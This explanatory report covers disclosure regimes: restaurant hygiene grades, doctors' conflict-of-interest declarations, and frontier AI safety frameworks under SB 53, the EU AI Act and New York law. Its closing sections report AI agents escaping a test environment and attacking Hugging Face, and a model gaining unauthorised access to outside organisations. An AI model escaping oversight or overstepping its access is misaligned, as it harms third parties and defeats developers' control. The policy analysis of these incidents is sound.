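Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and diners' behaviour, so the grades may still have made kitchens cleaner. The share of restaurants with an A rose from 58 percent when the programme began to 83 percent in 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project, a research group. Some of that increase may have occurred because inspectors became reluctant to give a B once customers could see it.

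Reputation already had some influence on hygiene before the grades. In an article for the magazine *Choices*, Jin and Leslie reported that chain restaurants had been cleaner on average than independent ones. A diner who gets ill at one branch may avoid them all, which gives the chain more to lose. Franchised restaurants tended to be less clean than company-owned ones, perhaps because a franchisee bears only part of the damage to the brand.

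Newer evidence from New York supports grades. Salmonella infections fell by 5.3 percent a year in the city compared with the rest of the state after grading began, according to Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018). The comparison covers 2011 to 2015 and the five years before. As in the Los Angeles study, a change in the city's food supply could produce the same pattern. Introducing grades in randomly chosen districts of a city would provide better evidence.

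## Conflict-of-interest statements: when declaring is not enough

A surgeon who earns $50,000 a year consulting for a device maker may also publish studies of its devices. She has a conflict of interest, which means she stands to gain from one answer to a question on which others trust her judgement. A journal can require her to declare the fees, or refuse to publish the studies. Medical journals usually require only a declaration, partly because companies fund so much research and consult so many leading specialists that a ban would exclude a lot of expertise.

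Even a complete and truthful conflict-of-interest statement may be of little use. A reader who learns about the surgeon's fees has a reason to be suspicious of her study, but still does not know whether it is wrong or by how much, whereas a shopper can learn from a nutrition label how much salt is in a soup.

### Checking statements against the companies' records

American readers had no easy way to check such statements until the government opened a database called Open Payments in September 2014. A 2010 law, the Physician Payments Sunshine Act, makes drug and device companies report any payment to a doctor over $10, and smaller payments that add up to more than $100 in a year. Anyone can now compare a doctor's statement with the companies' reports, much as a tax authority compares a declared salary with the employer's report. The reporting costs companies an estimated $180 million a year,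 according to *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act* (Cheng, Duan and Zhou, 2024).

Many statements were incomplete. Nguyen, Joly-Chevrier and colleagues (2023), in *Financial Disclosures Reported by Industry Among Authors*, checked 24 treatment guidelines from the American Academy of Ophthalmology. In 149 cases an author had declared no financial interests, and in 81 of these (54.4 percent) the database listed payments for the same period. Each case is one author on one guideline, so an author who wrote eight guidelines counts eight times. One panel of nine doctors, who wrote six guidelines, accounts for 39 of the 81 cases. The median undeclared total was $332, but the largest was almost $80,000.

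Surgeons implant pelvic mesh to treat prolapse and incontinence, and some patients have reported serious harm from it. Coderre-Ball and Phillips (2024), in *Extent, transparency and impact of industry funding for pelvic mesh research*, examined 56 studies of the mesh by 247 American doctors. About 40 percent of the doctors declared no conflict of interest but had received payments. Another 20 received payments and made no declaration. Of the 121 doctors in these two groups, 54 received less than $1,000 in total and 11 received more than $100,000.

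Doctors do not reliably declare large payments either. *Disclosure of Conflict of Interest at a Professional Surgical Society Annual Meeting* (Chhabra, Madan and Tichansky, 2025) counted only authors who had received more than $10,000 over two years. At the society's 2023 meeting, 36 of 73 such authors disclosed a conflict. *Potential conflict of interest of SAGES annual meeting presentations* (Chhabra, Madan and Tichansky, 2026) added the 2024 meeting and again found that about half had disclosed (83 of 165). Both papers conclude that most authors disclosed properly, but most of those authors had no large payments to disclose. Nearly half of those who did disclose left out at least one company that had paid them.

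### Why the results differ so much

These studies used different rules for which payments an author should have declared and calculated their percentages from different groups. To put them on a common basis, the table includes only authors with recorded payments and shows how many declared nothing. It adds *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Propensity Score-Matched Studies Evaluating Biologics and Biosimilars*, which looked at research on drugs for inflammatory bowel disease.

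| Authors | Payments that counted | Share of paid authors who declared none |
|---|---|---|
| Pelvic mesh researchers | More than $100 over three years, from any drug or device company | 81 percent |
| Eye-care guideline authors | Any recorded payment | 72 percent |
| Authors at the surgical meetings | More than $10,000 over two years | 50 percent |
| Bowel disease researchers | Only payments relevant to the study | 13 percent |

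The two studies that counted almost any payment found the most omissions, and the study that counted only relevant payments found the fewest. The studies also covered different specialties, so the counting rules may not explain the whole gap. The mesh study also counted payments from the year after publication, which an author could hardly have declared.

*Discrepancies in self-reported financial conflicts of interest disclosures by physicians* (Taheri, Kirubarajan and colleagues, 2021) combined 40 such studies, nearly all of them American. On average, 66 percent of authors with recorded payments had left something out, but the share ranged from 8 to 99 percent across studies, so the average is a poor guide to any one field. The undeclared payments made up only 33 percent of the money, because authors mostly omitted small sums such as meals. If nine doctors each leave out a $100 dinner and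 a tenth declares a $50,000 fee, 90 percent of the statements are incomplete but less than 2 percent of the money is missing.

Counting papers instead of people makes disclosure look worse, because a paper counts as incomplete if even one author omits something. Taheri and colleagues found omissions in 81 percent of papers. If each of six authors independently had a 25 percent chance of omitting something, 82 percent of their papers would contain an omission.

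When authors explained an omission, they most often said that the payment was irrelevant to the work. But in the median study that checked, 45 percent of the undeclared payments were directly or indirectly related to the work.

The Open Payments database also contains errors. A company may list a payment that the doctor declined, or credit a payment to the wrong person. Madan, one of the three surgeons who studied the surgical meetings, found payments under his own name that probably went to someone else with the same name. The database also omits some conflicts, such as a spouse's job at the company. A mismatch between the database and an author's disclosure is therefore a reason to ask the author about it, but does not prove concealment.

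A regulator can prevent many of these disputes by stating in advance which companies, years and sums count, instead of leaving authors to judge relevance. Chhabra and colleagues want to abolish the phrase "no relevant disclosures" and make speakers state dollar amounts, since a speaker with $500 and one with $500,000 can now show the same disclosure slide. They also suggest generating the statements automatically from Open Payments, so that authors would only have to correct mistakes and add what the database omits.

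### How declaring can make advice worse

Even if every doctor declared every payment, patients and readers could still end up worse off. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment in which advisers estimated the value of a jar of coins for people who had to guess it. The guessers earned more for accuracy, but the advisers earned more when the guess was high. Advisers exaggerated the value even when the guessers did not know about this conflict, and much more when they did. Guessers who knew expected some exaggeration but allowed for too little of it, so disclosure left them worse off.

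Cain and colleagues proposed two reasons for the extra exaggeration. One is moral licensing, in which advisers feel free to serve themselves because the other person has been warned. The other is strategic exaggeration, in which an adviser who wants a guess of $20 and expects the guesser to subtract $4 says $24. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested both mechanisms and identified a remedy for the guessers' mistake: showing them biased and unbiased advice side by side.

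In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) reproduced the harm with 97 pairs of people. In each pair, one person, the adviser, knew that 409 of the 900 dots in a grid were filled. The other person saw only nine of the dots and earned $5 for guessing the number filled to within ten. The adviser earned $5 if the guess was too high and $10 if it was at least 100 too high.

Advisers who could keep their conflict of interest secret overstated the number of dots by 29 on average, and those who had to disclose it overstated the number by 92. People who learned of the conflict reported less trust in the advice, but their guesses were still 100 dots too high on average, compared with 14 when the conflict stayed secret. Disclosure raised the advisers' average earnings from $3.53 to $6.09.

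### When the adviser can refuse the conflict

The result reversed when advisers could decline the conflict of interest. In a second experiment, with 101 pairs, each adviser chose between earning $5 if the guess was accurate and $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high. When the choice was secret, 63 percent of advisers took the $10 deal, but only 33 percent did when they would have to disclose it. With disclosure, the average overstatement fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of accurate guesses rose from 14 to 35 percent.

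Disclosure helped because it led more advisers to refuse the conflict. Among those who accepted it, disclosure no longer made the advice significantly more biased. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that people feel licensed to exaggerate when they could not avoid the conflict, but find it harder to feel blameless when they chose it. This explanation is plausible but not established, since the experiment had only 48 conflicted advisers.

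Advisers who refused the conflict earned an average of $1.79, compared with $3.33 for those who accepted it, and most of those who refused gave an ethical reason. But so little money was at stake that the experiment cannot show how many surgeons would give up $50,000.

A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, added a group who could choose whether to disclose. Of the advisers, 39 percent accepted the conflict when it was kept secret, 16 percent when disclosure was compulsory and 24 percent when it was voluntary. In the voluntary group, all 65 advisers who refused the conflict said so, while 9 of the 20 who accepted it stayed silent. Voluntary disclosure did nearly as well as compulsory disclosure, but every guesser received a notice if the adviser had chosen to stay silent. Readers outside a laboratory get no such notice and are often not suspicious enough of silence, as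 the earlier experiment on unravelling found.

These results suggest that a duty to declare improves conduct when people can avoid the conflict without too much hardship and expect others to notice the declaration. A doctor can easily pay for her own lunch instead of accepting one from a drug company. A researcher whose only possible funder is the drug's maker has much less choice, and a company that judges the safety of its own product has none. For them, declaring the conflict does not remove it and may make them feel less guilty about giving in to it.

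### The dispute over the laboratory results

Other experiments have found that disclosure reduces bias when advisers have a reputation to protect, when clients can punish bad advice, or when professional norms put clients first. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) objects that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to identify. In some of them, the advisers knew a narrow range that contained the true value, so anyone who recommended a figure outside it was plainly lying. But a doctor with a conflict of interest usually believes her own advice. During the opioid crisis, for instance, many doctors with ties to the manufacturers could plausibly have thought the drugs were right for their patients.

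Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the objection is good. It also applies to the grid experiments, where advisers knew the exact number of dots. It weakens the finding about avoidable conflicts less, because disclosure there changed the decision to accept a conflict. A doctor knows that she has accepted a fee, even though she may not notice that it has biased her judgement.

Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, tested whether reputation helps when nobody can prove that an adviser lied. They again used coin jars, whose value is so hard to judge that an adviser can always claim an honest mistake. Clients rated their advisers from one to five stars and used the ratings to choose an adviser in later rounds. An adviser earned 75 cents for each client who chose them, and another 50 cents if the client then picked a particular jar.

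In Deck and Tracy's experiment, a bonus attached to a jar of money had no detectable effect on advisers' estimates of its value without disclosure. With disclosure, advisers valued the same jar about 52 cents higher when it carried the bonus. That bias is small compared with the jars' average value of about $18, and each version of the experiment had only 18 advisers. Still, the result supports the view that disclosure can do harm even when advisers care about their reputation. It does not contradict Sah and Loewenstein, because Deck and Tracy's advisers could not refuse the bonus.

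### What readers do with the warning

Journals hope that declarations will help expert readers judge a paper. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) tested this in a randomised trial at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Between 2014 and 2018, the journal sent authors' declarations to about half of its reviewers and withheld them from the rest. Each paper in the main comparison had reviewers from both groups.

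Authors' declarations made no difference to reviewers' scores. Reviewers who received them gave papers an average of 2.74 out of 5, and the others gave 2.70. For papers whose authors declared a conflict, the averages were 2.96 with the declarations and 2.85 without, so seeing them did not lower the scores. Most reviewers remembered the declarations, and reviewers generally believed they could correct for a conflict once they knew about it.

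The trial is less conclusive about company funding, the conflict that worries people most. Of the 525 papers with a declared conflict, only 115 reported money from a company, and many of the others reported grants from governments, charities or universities. For the company-funded papers, the data are compatible with a drop of up to about a quarter of a point. John and colleagues also point out that nobody had told the reviewers how to respond. A reviewer might reasonably ignore the funding and judge the methods, but that approach will miss some bias, because company-funded trials favour their sponsors more often even after allowing for study quality.

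Patients do not seem to react much more than reviewers. Deck and Tracy cite a study in which patients who learned about payments to their doctors trusted the doctors as much as before and were just as likely to keep their appointments. Some patients may even feel pressure to follow the advice. According to Cain and Banker, people who learn of a conflict trust the advice less but worry that rejecting it will look like an accusation. They find it easier to reject the advice when they can decide away from the adviser.

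### What companies and doctors changed

If readers seldom react to disclosures, any benefit has to come mainly from doctors and companies changing their behaviour to stay out of the record. Cheng and colleagues compared Massachusetts and Minnesota, which had their own disclosure laws before the federal one, with neighbouring states that did not. After the federal law, four large drug companies bought meals for nearly 900 fewer doctors a year in the average neighbouring state, relative to the trend in either Massachusetts or Minnesota. Payments for travel did not change significantly. The figures from before the law come from companies that legal settlements had already forced to publish their payments, so going from complete secrecy to disclosure might have had a larger effect.

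Payments to surgeons changed differently. *Impact of US industry payment disclosure laws on payments to surgeons* used makers of hip and knee implants as a comparison group, because a 2007 settlement had already required them to publish their payments. After the federal law, surgeons received more payments, but the median value fell, and the additional payments were mostly for food and drink. Research funding did not change, which is some reassurance for people who fear that disclosure will drive away useful collaboration.

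Disclosure may mostly deter doctors for whom the payments were worth little in the first place. Deck and Tracy cite one study which found that the federal law led companies to pay more money to fewer doctors. They cite another which found that, in states that required public disclosure, payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 but rose for those who had accepted more. Sah and Loewenstein argued that disclosure deters more strongly when the temptation is greater, because a free holiday looks much worse in public than a free pen, but this evidence on large payments does not support that.

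It is harder to tell whether patients got better treatment. After Massachusetts passed its disclosure law, doctors prescribed fewer antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins, according to another study that Deck and Tracy cite. But prescriptions fell for generic drugs as well as branded ones. If doctors had only stopped favouring expensive brands, generic prescriptions should have risen.

### Declaring, forbidding or replacing the judge

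The evidence for forbidding conflicts is also limited. *Physician Payments from Industry Are Associated with Greater Medicare Part D Prescribing* cites a review of three observational studies of rules restricting doctors' contact with drug company representatives. Under those rules, doctors prescribed more generic, unpromoted or recommended first-choice drugs. Changes in prescribing are closer to what patients need than changes in the number of meals doctors accept from industry, but hospitals that adopt such rules may also be more careful in other ways.

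A ban still requires accurate declarations, because someone has to know who has a conflict. The Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, recommends that at least half of the members of a guideline committee have no conflicts. All 24 eye-care guidelines met this standard according to their authors' own statements, but Nguyen and colleagues found that 16 failed it once they counted the payments in the database. Some of those payments were trivial, so a ban, like a duty to declare, needs a sensible minimum sum.

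Whether to exclude someone with a conflict of interest should depend on how easily they can be replaced. A guideline committee needs about eight doctors and has thousands to choose from, so it can exclude anyone with substantial payments from an affected company. A trial of a new implant may need the surgeon who helped to design it. If so, the journal can publish her fees and have an independent statistician repeat the analysis, which would give readers an unbiased result to compare with her conclusions. John and colleagues similarly suggest that editors send papers with serious conflicts to an extra reviewer or an expert in research methods.

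Regulators can also combine the two approaches by requiring people to declare modest payments and excluding those who receive large ones. Chhabra and colleagues propose that a doctor who receives more than $161,220 a year from one company, twice the median US household income, should count as its de facto employee. Accreditation rules already bar companies' employees from teaching on courses for doctors. A fixed limit would tempt companies to pay just under it, much as Chilean cereal makers kept sugar just under a limit, so speakers below the limit should still have to state the exact amount they receive.

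## What frontier AI developers declare and how well it has held up

A company that tests its own AI model for dangerous capabilities has an unavoidable conflict of interest. Until recently, it could also decide what to declare about the results. Twelve developers published safety frameworks after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, and lawmakers have since based legal duties on these frameworks. The European Union's duties took effect in August 2025 and California's in January 2026. New York's will follow on 1 January 2027.

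### California's duty to follow a self-written framework

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the precautions those thresholds trigger, the use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased models.

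As with food safety plans, the law prescribes the topics but lets the company decide how to address them. For example, a developer must describe its approach to outside assessment, but the law sets no minimum for how much assessment it must have.

Large developers also have to make several other declarations:

- When they release a new model, they publish a transparency report, which summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators.
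- When they materially change the framework, they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.
- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose, they send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from using their models inside the company.
- They report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

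A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

The duty to report critical safety incidents is narrower than it sounds. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if it causes death or injury, and other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. If an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems, its developer would probably not have to report it unless someone was hurt or the agent had deceived the developer in this way.

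SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework. It exempts statements the developer made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption protects honest mistakes like Boeing's, but it also requires the state to examine what the company knew.

The public can read the frameworks and transparency reports, although developers may redact trade secrets and security details. Incident reports and the summaries about internal use are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual report on incidents, but it will contain only anonymised, aggregated information, so customers will not be able to use it to find out which developer had the most incidents.

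Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in about 18 hours. If a false statement has a 10 percent chance of leading to a penalty, the expected fine is at most $100,000, which a developer could easily recover by releasing a model a little sooner. The total would be higher if a court counted several violations, but it is legally unclear what counts as a violation of a framework, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

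SB 53 does more for insiders. It bars developers from retaliating against employees who report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. These rules cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 doesn't offer whistleblowers the kind of reward that seems to have brought out evidence of health care fraud.

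### Europe's regulator and New York's new office

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, and most of the relevant developers have signed a Code of Practice to show that they comply. The Code requires signatories to maintain a safety framework, assess it at least every twelve months, and send each update to the European Commission's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog stating how and why the framework changed (Zhu, 2026, *Silent Revision*). The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

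Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own tests on a model and order a developer to reduce risks. It can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million.

The office prefers to start with private "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers when these are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Outsiders will therefore see little of its early work. The office has also opened a confidential channel through which people who work with developers can report violations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency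 requirements* (2026).

New York's RAISE Act largely copies SB 53, but the amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires a little more detail in frameworks and much faster incident reports. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of concluding that it occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it did. A company therefore can't postpone the deadline by putting off its conclusion. But the definition of an incident is as narrow as California's.

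New York will also have a dedicated office within its Department of Financial Services. The office will charge large developers for its costs, so its funding won't depend on any one company's goodwill. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The original version allowed $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Legislators also dropped the outside audits and whistleblower protections that earlier drafts included, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

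| | California, SB 53 | EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers declare | Framework, justified changes, risk summaries, incidents | Framework, updates with a changelog, documents on request | Much the same as in California, plus a disclosure statement every two years |
| Who checks | No routine checker; the attorney general can investigate and sue | The AI Office, which can test the model itself | A new state office; the attorney general can sue |
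| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Insider protection | Ban on retaliation against safety staff; anonymous internal channel | Confidential channel to the AI Office | None in the act itself |

The federal government may weaken the state laws. A White House executive order seeks to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. An executive order does not repeal a state law, but SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law preempts it. SB 53 also allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports made under federal rules in place of the ones it requires, if those rules are at least as strict.

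### How much the frameworks commit developers to

Requiring developers to follow their frameworks does little if the frameworks are weak. Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the research group SaferAI, scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

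The researchers combined the best score that any developer achieved on each criterion and found that a developer matching all of them would score 54 percent, three times the median. This suggests that low scores don't only reflect criteria that nobody yet knows how to meet. The gap was widest in governance, including who makes decisions and who can challenge them, where the combined best was 75 percent and the median was 20 percent. Seven of the twelve developers scored zero on internal audit, which other industries have practised for decades.

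Many commitments were too vague for an outsider to test. Every developer scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and the thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". Most frameworks used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps such as pausing development. A developer that promises only to consider a pause can release the model without breaking its promise. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are more useful to developers themselves than to outsiders trying to hold developers to account.

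These scores depend on judgement. Some of the researchers had also written the risk management proposal that the criteria are based on, and a critic could reasonably weigh the criteria differently. The scores also measure only written commitments, so a developer that is cautious in practice but has a short framework would score badly. But the researchers published the quotation and reasoning behind each of the 780 scores, so their judgements are much easier to check than most of the frameworks.

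The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a broader measure, scores developers on which kinds of information they publish about their models, but not on whether that information is true. Zhu notes that its successive editions, the latest from 2025, found that transparency improved at first and then declined.

### Counting silent revisions

Both laws allow developers to change their frameworks, and developers have good reasons to do so as the technology advances. But readers who relied on the old version need to know what changed. Developers usually publish some account of a revision, such as a changelog or blog post. A silent revision is a material change that this account does not identify.

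Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of all twelve developers' frameworks and made twelve comparisons between successive versions. Zhu split each framework into individual commitments and matched each one with its successor, which produced 710 entries. A change counted as material if it affected the commitment's scope, its threshold, who had to act, how strongly it bound the developer (such as a change from "will" to "may"), what the developer would disclose, or what would follow from a result. New section numbers did not count as material changes.

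Zhu then asked whether somebody who read only the developer's account would learn about each change. The answer could be yes, partly or no:

- Meta's old framework ruled out releasing a model that reached its "high" risk threshold, while the new one allows release with sufficient safeguards. Meta's changelog stated this, so the change was announced.
- Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and changed this to at least every twelve. Its changelog mentioned "adjusting the update cadence" but did not state that the discussions could become rarer. This was partly announced.
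- OpenAI had promised to keep enabling external research and government access so that outsiders could help test its models. The next version had only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and none of the twelve items in the changelog mentioned the difference. This was silent.

The treatment of partly announced changes makes a large difference to the result. The strict standard counts them as silent, and the lenient standard does not:

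strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Developers had published an account in eight of the twelve cases, which contained 392 material changes. They announced 140 of these changes, partly announced 134 and did not announce 118. The rate of unannounced changes is therefore 64 percent if partly announced changes are included (the strict rate) and 30 percent if they are not (the lenient rate).

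| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56 percent | 15 percent |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67 percent | 31 percent |
| OpenAI, first version to 2 | 42 | 57 percent | 24 percent |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75 percent | 41 percent |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48 percent | 11 percent |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67 percent | 42 percent |
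| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 86 percent | 62 percent |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71 percent | 25 percent |

The other four cases were revisions by xAI, which published no account of any of them. Zhu leaves their 88 changes out of both rates. Counting those changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71 percent and the lenient rate to 43 percent. But Zhu also leaves out five revisions for which Anthropic published a redline, a copy with every edit marked. Including those would lower the rates.

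Longer accounts were not clearly better. In its account of version 3.0, which ran to more than 14,000 words, Anthropic explained why it was loosening some of its commitments but did not mention that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. A redline solves most of this problem. In one of Anthropic's redlined revisions that Zhu traced, the redline marked all five material changes, while the written summaries alone failed to identify two of them under the strict standard. Anthropic did not publish a redline for version 3.0, its largest revision.

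Developers replaced nine files with changed text under the same web address or version label, and two of those replacements contained material changes. Two people with copies of the same framework could therefore be reading different promises.

### Whether the commitments got weaker

Across all twelve cases, 75 percent of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. This figure excludes 173 new commitments. If all of those counted as strengthenings, a little under half of all material changes would be weakenings. Neither figure measures whether a framework became weaker overall, because some changes matter more than others. Losing a promise to pause development, for example, may outweigh gaining ten promises to hold meetings.

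The coding rules also push the figure up slightly, because Zhu counted a commitment as weakened even if it became stronger in another respect. Without these mixed cases, the share is 70 percent.

The changes to numerical thresholds matter most to anyone who wants to check a developer's conduct. Google DeepMind had described one danger level as a substantial acceleration in AI progress, such as a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate. It removed the example and the dates, and said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its definitions. xAI had set a limit on how often its model could give dishonest answers in a named test, but in June 2026 it replaced that limit with general criteria for acceptable risk. Outsiders could have run the test to check whether xAI was exceeding the old limit, but they have no such test for the new criteria.

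There is no sign yet that SB 53 has sped up the weakening of commitments, though it gives developers a reason to promise less. Weakenings made up 78 percent of changes to existing commitments in revisions before the law took effect and 72 percent afterwards. The duty to justify changes has not made them easier to find either. The strict rate of silent revision was 60 percent in the three documented revisions before 2026 and 67 percent in the five after. Eight revisions are too few to measure the law's effect, but the result is unsurprising, because a developer can explain why its framework changed without listing what changed. Anthropic publishes a changelog for a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, whose promises about updates closely follow SB 53's wording. But it has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so readers cannot check the changelog against them.

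Developers' accounts mentioned weakenings of their safety frameworks about as often as strengthenings, but were vaguer about the weakenings. Under the strict standard, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. Under the lenient standard, the figures were 33 and 30 percent. The vagueness could be deliberate, or the people who write changelogs may be more interested in what they have added.

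### How far to trust the coding

Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, did most of the first round of coding by comparing the texts according to Zhu's written rules. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and spot-checked 45 of the rest, which led to one change. Claude models also repeated the coding several times as a check, and Zhu re-examined every entry where the results differed. No other person coded the documents independently.

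Agreement between versions of Claude is weak evidence that they are right, because they may share the same mistakes. Claude was also judging the framework of its own maker, Anthropic, alongside those of Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic's rates are neither unusually high nor unusually low, which is mildly reassuring. Zhu has released the texts, codes and reasons, so a sceptic can redo any part of the work.

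The strict rate is more robust than the lenient rate. It moved only from 67 to 64 percent during the checks, while the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 percent as Zhu reclassified many silent changes as partly announced. Two other Claude models coded a sample of the changes and disagreed with Zhu mostly about whether changes were "announced" or "partly announced". Their agreement on this question was below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions, but their strict rates for the sample were only 3 to 6 percentage points lower than Zhu's.

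The results also depend on the unit of counting, because splitting one promise into three turns one unannounced change into three. When Zhu counted whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments, and treated a section as announced if the account identified any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49 percent and the lenient rate to 20 percent. We can fairly conclude that a reader of the developers' accounts would miss or misunderstand a large share of the changes, but not that the share is exactly two thirds.

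### Complaints, a lawsuit and a European inquiry

A developer can keep acting on a promise after weakening it on paper, or ignore a promise that is still in its framework. Detecting either requires comparing the framework with the developer's conduct, and outsiders seldom have the evidence to do that. Early in 2026, OpenAI faced a complaint that it had breached SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty under SB 53, and the law doesn't require the attorney general to investigate a complaint or explain a decision not to.

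The attorney general did sue OpenAI on 16 November 2026, over different events. In July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI had misled the public about its precautions. According to the state, OpenAI gave assurances that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but failed to follow its own internal policies. The state still has to prove these allegations.

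The title page of the complaint cites section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, California's unfair competition law, and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which concerns public nuisances. It does not cite SB 53. This may be because SB 53 lets the state recover a penalty but gives it no express power to make a developer change its practices, and the suit seeks court orders as well as money. SB 53 could still be relevant, because the unfair competition law also covers business practices that other statutes make unlawful.

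The Los Angeles Times reported in November that OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot". According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI said it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. If so, OpenAI's monitoring failed before its disclosure did. SB 53's deadlines start when a developer discovers an incident, so a company with poor monitoring will have fewer incidents to report and can report them later.

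The size of the wider problem is uncertain. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, according to a Fortune report that month. The two counts may use different definitions, so the difference of more than 60 may not be the number of incidents the company withheld. A published case might combine several losses of control, or involve an agent that misbehaved while still under control. Some incidents may also have happened or come to light between the two counts. Neither number shows how many incidents OpenAI had to report under SB 53, whose definition would exclude most events in which nobody was hurt.

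A full list of incidents, with dates and definitions, would settle the matter. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of, and answered subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is right, even an official with subpoena power could not get a complete declaration by asking for one.

The European AI Office has had a similar problem. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the office decided that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient, so it sent formal requests for information to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack and to Anthropic about a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Its questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor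 the use of their models. The office sent its first such requests to developers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December and that formal investigations could open before the end of the month.

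## Which conditions carry over to frontier AI safety frameworks

About 23,000 facilities filed toxic release reports for 1999, and Norway's environmental agency had some 2,000 importers to monitor. Only twelve companies have published frontier AI safety frameworks, so a regulator could inspect all of them every year. That count comes from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

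In most other respects, AI developers are harder to check than factories. No instrument measures a model's danger the way a monitor at a refinery's fence measures benzene. Many of the people a disaster would harm are neither customers nor investors. A model can also do damage before its release, as OpenAI's models did when they attacked Hugging Face during a test.

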